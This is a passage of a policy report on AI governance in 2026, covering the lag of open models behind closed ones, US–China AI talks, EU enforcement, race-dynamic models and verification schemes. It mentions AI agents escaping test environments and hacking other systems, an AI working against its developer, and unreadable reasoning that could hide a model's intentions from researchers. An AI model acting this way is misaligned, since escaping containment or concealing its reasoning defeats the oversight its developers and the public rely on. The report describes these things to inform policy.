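Some people inside the leading companies want to go further. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it would also end the head start for outside defenders. The company would keep using the model, perhaps to build the next one. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is true of at least one danger, since an AI system that works against its developer can do so on the developer's own computers.

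### How far open models are behind

AISI made the newest measurement of the gap, which covers hacking. It gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the best open one, and counts the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models using two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, it matched a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

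On 8 December AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. According to Martin, Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. AISI concludes that the four-to-seven-month gap has "broadly held".

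Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi is better. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would complete two or fewer of ten attempts in about 38 percent of such tests, so two equally capable models could easily get these scores. The ranges also have no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

Raschka measures general ability instead of hacking. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between its weights becoming public and the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and since none had by 3 December, it had reached 93 days. Measuring the gap on release day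 therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Other measurements give a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeat the result in the October *Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI has also measured the average gap in general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can finish.

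| Measured by | What is compared | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, on short tasks and cyber ranges | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can finish | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, on a combined index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, on three new cyber ranges | December 2026 | About 5 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Epoch AI | General ability, on a combined index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
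| Raschka | General ability, on a different combined index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

All these figures compare models that people outside the developer can use. Companies may have had equally strong private models earlier, as Raschka points out, so the true gap is probably longer.

#### Why the gap is longer for hacking

Open models seem to trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, and part of the reason may be distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. If the accusation is true, Fable's safeguards could have kept hacking skills out of the outputs used to train Kimi K3.

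Kimi K3's test results in July fit this explanation. NIST, a US government standards agency, reports that K3 failed to produce the most serious kind of software attack in all 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. By November, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. The two results come from different tests, but they suggest that withholding hacking answers from customers won't hold open models back for long.

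The gap could shrink further. Mozilla finds that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings. Open models gain on them by about 0.075 doublings a month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5), so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. This projection is uncertain because both trends are short, and because open developers learn partly from closed models, which gets harder as they catch up. AISI also finds that the gap in hacking has stayed about the same since July.

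### How the gap limits what closure can achieve

Keeping a model closed delays the spread of an ability by roughly the length of the gap between closed and open models. If that gap is five months and a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, somebody will probably publish a model with the same ability in about five months, even if the first developer never releases its own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the abilities of late-2026 closed models are likely to reach open-weight models in 2027.

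Defenders need some of that time to gain access to the closed model, find the flaws, and write and install the fixes. If access takes one month and finding and fixing the flaws takes two, the fixes are ready at the end of month three. An organisation that installs them at once has two months to spare, but one that takes six months is exposed for four months, until the end of month nine. With a gap of 18 months, as in the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, that second organisation would have nine months to spare.

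The fixes can also help attackers, because comparing a program before and after a fix can reveal the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on a popular browser, for about $1,000 each. The time between writing a fix and installing it is therefore dangerous even while open models lag behind the best closed ones.

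A delay is most useful when people can use the time to build defenses. They can repair software in weeks or months. If the dangerous ability were helping someone make a biological weapon, better vaccines and disease monitoring would probably take longer than five months, and keeping the model closed would mostly postpone the risk.

The length of the gap depends on the most capable developer still willing to publish, so no single company controls it. If Anthropic restricts its models but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai keep publishing theirs, the gap remains a matter of months. Anthropic might lengthen it a little by keeping a model entirely internal, because competitors then couldn't distil it, but closure that lasts for years would require all the leading Chinese and American developers to stop publishing. The access axis therefore depends partly on the governance axis, because companies in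 rival countries are unlikely to all stop without an agreement between their governments or separate national bans that happen to coincide.

In a closed future with a five-month gap, a government should put its money into installing fixes quickly. With an 18-month gap, it has time to replace old systems and should worry more about the power of the few companies that are ahead.

### Whether to publish the strongest models

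Supporters of openness include the writer Ramez Naam and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the essay *The fight over open source AI* in 2026. The firm has a commercial interest in openness because many of the start-ups it invests in would pay more for AI if governments restricted open models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

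*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems. This addresses a weakness of Project Glasswing, since a small hospital with its own old program can download Kimi without anyone's approval. The short gap also strengthens the case for openness. If attackers will have the same ability in five months anyway, restriction protects people only briefly, while researchers and small firms lose out every time a developer withholds a model.

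Those who favour restriction can reply that publishing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can still release the harmless model later, losing a few months' benefits, but cannot take back the dangerous one. They can also doubt that the hospital would use Kimi well, since running a model of that size takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, and fixing what it finds takes staff. An attacker can search thousands of organisations for the few that have done nothing.

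Much therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers use a newly published model faster. AISI's tests don't measure this, because the simulated networks have no defenders. It probably varies by organisation. Large technology companies can use a new model within days, and are also the most likely to have had Mythos already. Small organisations gain the most from open access in principle but are the slowest to act on it. For models at the frontier of hacking ability, this favours delaying open release long enough for the large companies to fix the software everyone else uses.

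Such a delay would hold back less innovation than a general ban on open models. A model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone is small and far from the frontier. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses an open Kimi model for its "lower-level work", Fortune reports. Neither use needs the strongest hacking ability. The trade-off is harder for a model like K3.1 Pro, which is valuable to businesses because it programs nearly as well as the best closed models. Moonshot tried to remove the model's hacking ability while keeping its programming skill, but the published version could still exploit four-fifths of the flaws in its test.

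## US–China talks and EU enforcement: what aligned rules do to safety and innovation

Only an agreement between governments is likely to make American and Chinese developers stop publishing strong models at the same time. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began official talks about AI in the second half of 2026, but the talks have produced no rules. In the same period, the European Union gained the power to punish developers that break its AI law, which has detailed rules that neither the United States nor China shares.

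### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Four days earlier, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Chinese commentators argued that the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the race.

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. China's list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI in its seventh item. That item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

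The White House's version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same two commitments in almost the same words. The main difference is the use of "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use this term, but China's list still uses "AI".

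Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco, officials would not be able to tell from these statements whether they should warn the other side.

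Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which did not limit any weapons either. Less than two months after agreeing to the hotline in June 1963, the two sides signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The hotline didn't cause the ban, which they had been negotiating since 1958, and there is no similar negotiation alongside the AI channel.

### What officials only said

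Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. He gave two versions of it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second.

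Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language account from China's state news agency, reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, not a joint pledge. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

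Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

| Commitment | Who announced it | Form | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | Written, in separate statements | What the talks should produce |
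| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Written, in separate statements | Which incidents count, who answers, what happens next |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, September | A written intention to conclude one | Whether it would cover AI |
| Joint prevention of AI misuse | China's foreign minister, September | Spoken | What counts as misuse |
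| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | Spoken | Which decisions it covers |

The foreign minister's claim comes from Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

Other events that week point towards fragmentation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that Trump opposed global rules. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. That may be true of a promise about battlefield decisions, which would not make either side fall behind in AI. A limit on AI development would be much harder to separate from competition.

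### What the European Commission can now do

Unlike the US–China statements, the EU's AI Act has duties, inspectors and fines. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

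For a year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models using its own staff or outside experts, and order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

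The first major cases may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models.

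Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under the Act's preamble, developers of systemic-risk models should take precautions throughout a model's life. If these lawyers are right, the Commission can do little about models that companies use only internally, even if those are their most capable ones.

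EU enforcement can improve safety outside the EU, even though it does not make rules common to the major powers. A developer that tests a model to satisfy EU rules will probably sell the same model in Brazil and Japan. The effect is weaker for rules that a developer can follow in one market and ignore in another, such as those on reporting incidents.

### Why rivals cut safety

Common rules matter for safety largely because of the race dynamic, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work in order not to fall behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of it. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the model has four parts:

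- Each team has a capability *c*, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *s*, whatever the losers chose.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much a team dislikes a rival's victory.

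Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. B can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting A win would give B only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so B cuts its safety to win.

A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level. The highest level that B has no reason to undercut is A's lead divided by enmity, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A therefore wins with a 40 percent risk of disaster. A closer race is more dangerous. If A's lead were only 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80 percent.

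Now suppose both teams have to use a safety level of 0.9. A still wins, but the risk falls to 10 percent. A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and B's from 0.3 to 0.45, so both gain from the rule. But B would gain even more by secretly breaking it. With a safety level just under 0.6, B would win and expect a payoff of almost 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger can increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to teams with complete enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2.

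| What each team knows | Average risk with two teams | Average risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to cut safety, because it cannot tell whether doing so would win the race, whereas a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up. But knowing less does not always lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formulas give a risk of 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both.

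### When rivals can slow down together

In that model, each team chooses once and one team wins everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, *g*, which is slower than a firm's full development speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

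Whether the firms race or pace (develop no faster than safety allows) depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two tied firms cannot keep pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable, but both firms racing in all circumstances is not. Between these limits, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects from the other.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. They set the risk at the equivalent of a constant 0.9. For tied firms, pacing together is worth 0.40 in units of starting profit and racing is worth about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340. An agreement could therefore help firms that already want to slow down, without forcing them. If the risk were below 0.5, an agreement would need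 penalties strong enough to make pacing more profitable than racing.

Faster safety research also makes pacing worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new AI system only when it is deployed, some time after it was built. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge of rivals therefore supports safety in their model, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it usually undermines safety. The results differ because a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what it learns by ending its own restraint, and this threat discourages cheating. Governments that share information about capabilities without agreeing on limits may be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

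Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States may be less willing than firms to slow down if they value military superiority for its own sake, or more willing because a government has to care about a disaster's victims as well as lost profits.

### Innovation under common and separate rules

Common rules help developers by replacing several approval processes with one and opening a larger market. Suppose safety tests cost €2 million in each of four jurisdictions. A start-up with annual revenue of €20 million would spend 40 percent of it on testing, or 10 percent if all four jurisdictions accepted one set of tests. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the cost is trivial either way, so duplicated rules mainly hurt smaller firms.

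The main danger of common rules is that every country makes the same mistake. For example, a worldwide limit based on the number of training operations might become useless if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. It might also block harmless models in every country, leaving no country with different rules to compare against. Changing the limit would require all the major powers to agree again.

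Common rules can also protect incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government-led pacing warn that it could mainly protect large firms and their profits. Governments tend to consult these firms when writing the rules. Safety and innovation conflict here, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model fewer competitors often means less danger. A rule that keeps new firms out could therefore reduce the risk of disaster while making AI more expensive and less innovative.

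Separate national rules let governments experiment. If one country requires chatbots to verify a user's age and another does not, researchers can compare the results, and other countries can copy the approach that works better. Separate rules also mean that a bad rule harms innovation in only one market.

But when rules differ, developers can move their work to the country with the weakest ones, and governments may weaken their own to keep them. Trying different rules in different countries also teaches less when harm crosses borders. If one country permits the release of a model that can attack power grids, its neighbours are exposed too and can't serve as a comparison. The case for common rules is therefore strongest for severe risks that spread between countries. For AI used in schools, hiring or medical advice, where harm is mostly local and governments can correct their mistakes, separate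 rules probably help innovation more, with little loss of safety.

### Verification

In the two-team example, B expects 0.45 from following the common rule and almost 0.6 from secretly breaking it. If inspectors catch B in time, both teams go back to racing and B expects 0.3. B therefore no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught reaches 50 percent, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Without inspections, each side has reason to suspect the other, and a state that expects its rival to cheat may cheat first.

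*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It starts with the advanced chips that large training runs need. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, chips could report their approximate location, based on how quickly they respond to servers in known places. Inspections could begin immediately, but location reporting would need chips that are harder to tamper with.

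Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing, and one method is to account for their time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations and a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A banned run would take about 694 million of the 876 million chip-hours the centre has in a year. If its operator can prove that more than 182 million chip-hours, or about 21 percent, went to permitted work, the centre cannot have completed a banned run by itself that year.

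This becomes much harder if data centres work together. Ten such centres would have 8.76 billion chip-hours, so their operators would have to account for about 92 percent of those hours. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

An operator could prove what the chips were used for by letting inspectors repeat part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that they can run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could also check the chip's activity without revealing company secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips.

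If an agreement required safety tests instead of limiting model size, inspectors would need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Secure areas inside chips can help them do this, although a well-funded state might break into them. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could reveal many kinds of cheating without any new technology.

Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. They argue that governments could compensate by giving inspectors more physical access, which could make verification feasible even at short notice. But they assume strong political will, and a government worried about espionage is unlikely to admit a rival's inspectors to its most advanced data centres.

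The military agreement that Bessent described would be especially hard to verify. Counting chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and a state could remove the approval step from its software in wartime. A ban on publishing certain models would be much easier to verify.

### Where the world stands in December 2026

In December 2026 the world is near the fragmented end of the governance axis. The United States, China and the EU have no common rules for frontier models and do not recognise one another's tests. Of the three, only the EU has an enforcer with powers over general-purpose models, and those powers apply only in its own market. The US–China channel might eventually carry useful warnings, but it gives neither side a way to check them.

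There are some reasons to expect movement towards alignment by 2030. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, and in Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draft an action plan for stable relations. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough in September but noted analysts valued regular contact between officials, which can continue when the leaders are on bad terms. The heads of several leading American developers have also supported slowing down, so a government proposing common limits would have some allies in the industry. The EU's first investigations could show other governments which kinds of inspection work.

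The obstacles are larger. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. Each government also has reason to think it could win the race, so any limit looks like a concession. Time is also short. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years to negotiate, and the missiles changed far less in that time than AI models do in one year. The foreign-policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations mostly expected fragmentation to last until 2035.

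A comprehensive treaty with inspections is therefore unlikely by 2030 unless a serious accident changes what both governments want. A narrower agreement is more plausible, such as a list of incidents that each side must report or matching bans on publishing models with certain dangerous abilities. Either would make global governance slightly more aligned without requiring American or Chinese inspectors to enter the other country's data centres.

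## The AI 2040 plan: can shared rules and open research go together?

A ban on publishing dangerous models is easier to verify than most AI rules, so a modest US–China agreement might well begin by closing access. This casts some doubt on the matrix's assumption that the major powers could share rules while capable models stay open.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is an unusually detailed attempt to combine international agreement with open research. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on 9 July and named Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among its six authors.

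The team recommends Plan A but gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

### The steps up to 2030

The American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while other governments follow their own interests. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describe roughly these steps:

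1. In the late 2020s, several models as alarming as Claude Mythos convince Washington that it cannot control AI while the race continues.
2. In 2029, the United States and China make a deal. Countries declare their computing power, and the whole world stops training new models for about six months.
3. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture them, so inspectors can check that they go only to licensed customers.
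4. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides audit.
5. By 2030 the monitoring is ready, and companies can resume training under a shared limit on capability. Both countries raise the limit at the same rate.

Most of the catching up happens after 2030. At the end of that year, an agreement and monitored data centres are in place, but there are not yet dozens of companies at the frontier.

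In the plan, China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Beijing may not believe it needs such an invasive deal, since the American lead is perhaps eight months and China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China.

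### What would be open

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code, experiments and training runs of frontier companies. Anyone could also pay for time in a research data centre and experiment on partly trained models, as the companies' own researchers do.

The weights and much of the training data would stay locked in the data centres, and no human could view them. Customers would use finished models through an interface, as they do now.

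To prevent theft, the plan would limit a research data centre to sending out about one megabyte a second, and a public database would record everything that left. If a model had a trillion parameters of one byte each, a thief using the whole connection could copy it in about 12 days (10¹² ÷ 10⁶ seconds). A thief who could use only a thousandth of the traffic without being noticed would need about 32 years. *Introducing Plan A* says that theft would take decades, but this is true only if somebody checks what leaves.

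The supplement compares total research transparency with three alternatives. The estimates of how much would leak are very rough.

| Proposal | What outsiders learn about the research | New training runs | Share of algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | What both governments approve for release | Yes | 47% |
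| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | No | No new algorithms to leak |

The AI Futures Project prefers the most open of the plan's four versions because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. All four keep the weights secure because, according to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a criminal needs far less computing power to train the refusals out of a finished model than to build a new one from published code.

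Krier, who works for an AI company, objected that presenting the plan as open was misleading when it bans open weights. The AI Futures Project replied that the main benefit of open software is that users can check whether it serves them, and that training code reveals more about this than weights, which nobody can yet interpret. A commenter pointed out that many good methods for examining a model need only the weights. One of the plan's authors then conceded that people could not fully audit the locked training data without help from AI.

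Krier is right under this matrix's definition of model access. Plan A belongs in the closed half because a developer could still withdraw a model. Yet outsiders could inspect and modify models much more than customers of a paid interface can today, and many more companies could build them. Plan A therefore shows that shared rules are compatible with open research and low concentration, but it is not an example of aligned governance with open weights.

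Plan A depends on joint control of chips, but the AI Futures Project does not consider either of the plan's choices about openness essential. It says less transparent versions would also be consistent with Plan A, and one of its authors replied to the critical essay that the plan would "still work OK" without the ban on open weights.

### How the parties would deter cheating

A country might hide 1.5 percent of chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Leaked algorithms would help it, so Plan A limits the search for better algorithms and tries to improve AI mainly by using more computing power.

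Cheating in a declared data centre would be harder because anyone could examine the records, not just a small team of inspectors. That would include competitors with the expertise and motive to expose a cheat.

Openness would also make some dangerous research less profitable. Most AI models reason in text that people can read, which helps researchers notice a model's bad intentions. A company might switch to a more efficient method that produces reasoning nobody can read. If competitors could copy the method at once, the company would gain little, though even a short head start might be worth something.

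The last deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's data centres. Without it, a deal that collapsed after several years could leave the world worse off, because both sides might by then have 10 or 100 times as much computing power to race with. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly the computing power they started with.

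The least convincing part of the plan is the proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats both host countries as merely convenient locations, and that being vulnerable does not necessarily make rivals behave.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying a data centre. A country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's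 chips to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that the loose structure was deliberate and still better than having no deal.

The monitoring is more plausible than the deterrent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### The Halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants an agreement with much tighter limits. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work. Countries would later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without risking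 a catastrophe, which might take decades.

Barnett and Scher compare this with three other scenarios. In the US National Project, Washington races to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects. The risk ratings below are theirs, and the second column shows the nearest corner of the matrix. "Lock-in" means getting stuck with a harmful regime, such as a global dictatorship.

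| Scenario | Nearest corner | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Aligned, closed | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Fragmented, closed | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Fragmented, open | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Fragmented, closed | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour the Halt, so they are weak evidence that it is the safest option. Nobody has written a scenario that combines aligned governance with open models, and the UK government's two sets of scenarios leave out that combination too.

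MIRI has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

Plan A includes a short halt in 2029, but its supporters reject a permanent one. They expect a long pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the two countries are worse. They also expect it to give secret projects more time. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the American–Russian arms treaties START and New START lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. Barnett and Scher themselves list the Halt's difficulty among its drawbacks and say it is not a complete strategy.

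The main disagreement is about publishing research. Once published, an algorithm is as hard to recall as a set of weights, and a good enough one could let a university train a dangerous model on its own computers. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that rivals who distrust each other could no longer make a verifiable deal then. The Halt's restrictions are safer if such an algorithm is likely to come from cheap, small-scale research, but publishing is much less risky if progress depends mostly on huge numbers of chips.

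### Safety through wide access

Both Plan A and the Halt would prevent people from running new frontier models on their own computers, which would reduce their privacy. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would eventually allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip) to serve customers without keeping records, compared with 100 billion, a million times as many, that keep them. A government that wanted to spy on its citizens would find most of their dealings with AI in data centres it already monitored.

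The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes emerging technologies, has published an alternative called the d/acc pathway, for "decentralized, democratic, and defensive acceleration". Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In this future, many independent groups drive progress, and society stays safe largely by becoming harder to harm. A second pathway, Tool AI, describes a future in which powerful systems assist people but have limited ability to act alone.

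Defensive technology is attractive when states distrust each other, because a country can repair its own software or improve its disease monitoring without a treaty. Much of the technology industry also favours wide access. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies also supported the letter, and that supporters of open models argue good people can use them for defence.

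Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack. This objection is strong for biology but weaker for hacking, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it. The d/acc pathway would therefore work better against some dangers than others, and the more dangerous published models become, the more it depends on defences that do not yet exist.

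### Why the axes are linked

Open weights weaken an agreement because nobody can take them back. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* reports that people can remove a published model's safeguards with minimal effort and that thousands of altered versions already circulate. A secret project could start with a published model and avoid most of the cost of training one. Open weights would also remove the reversibility that Plan A depends on, since governments can destroy a data centre but not every copy of a file. These problems would arise even if only one country still allowed publication.

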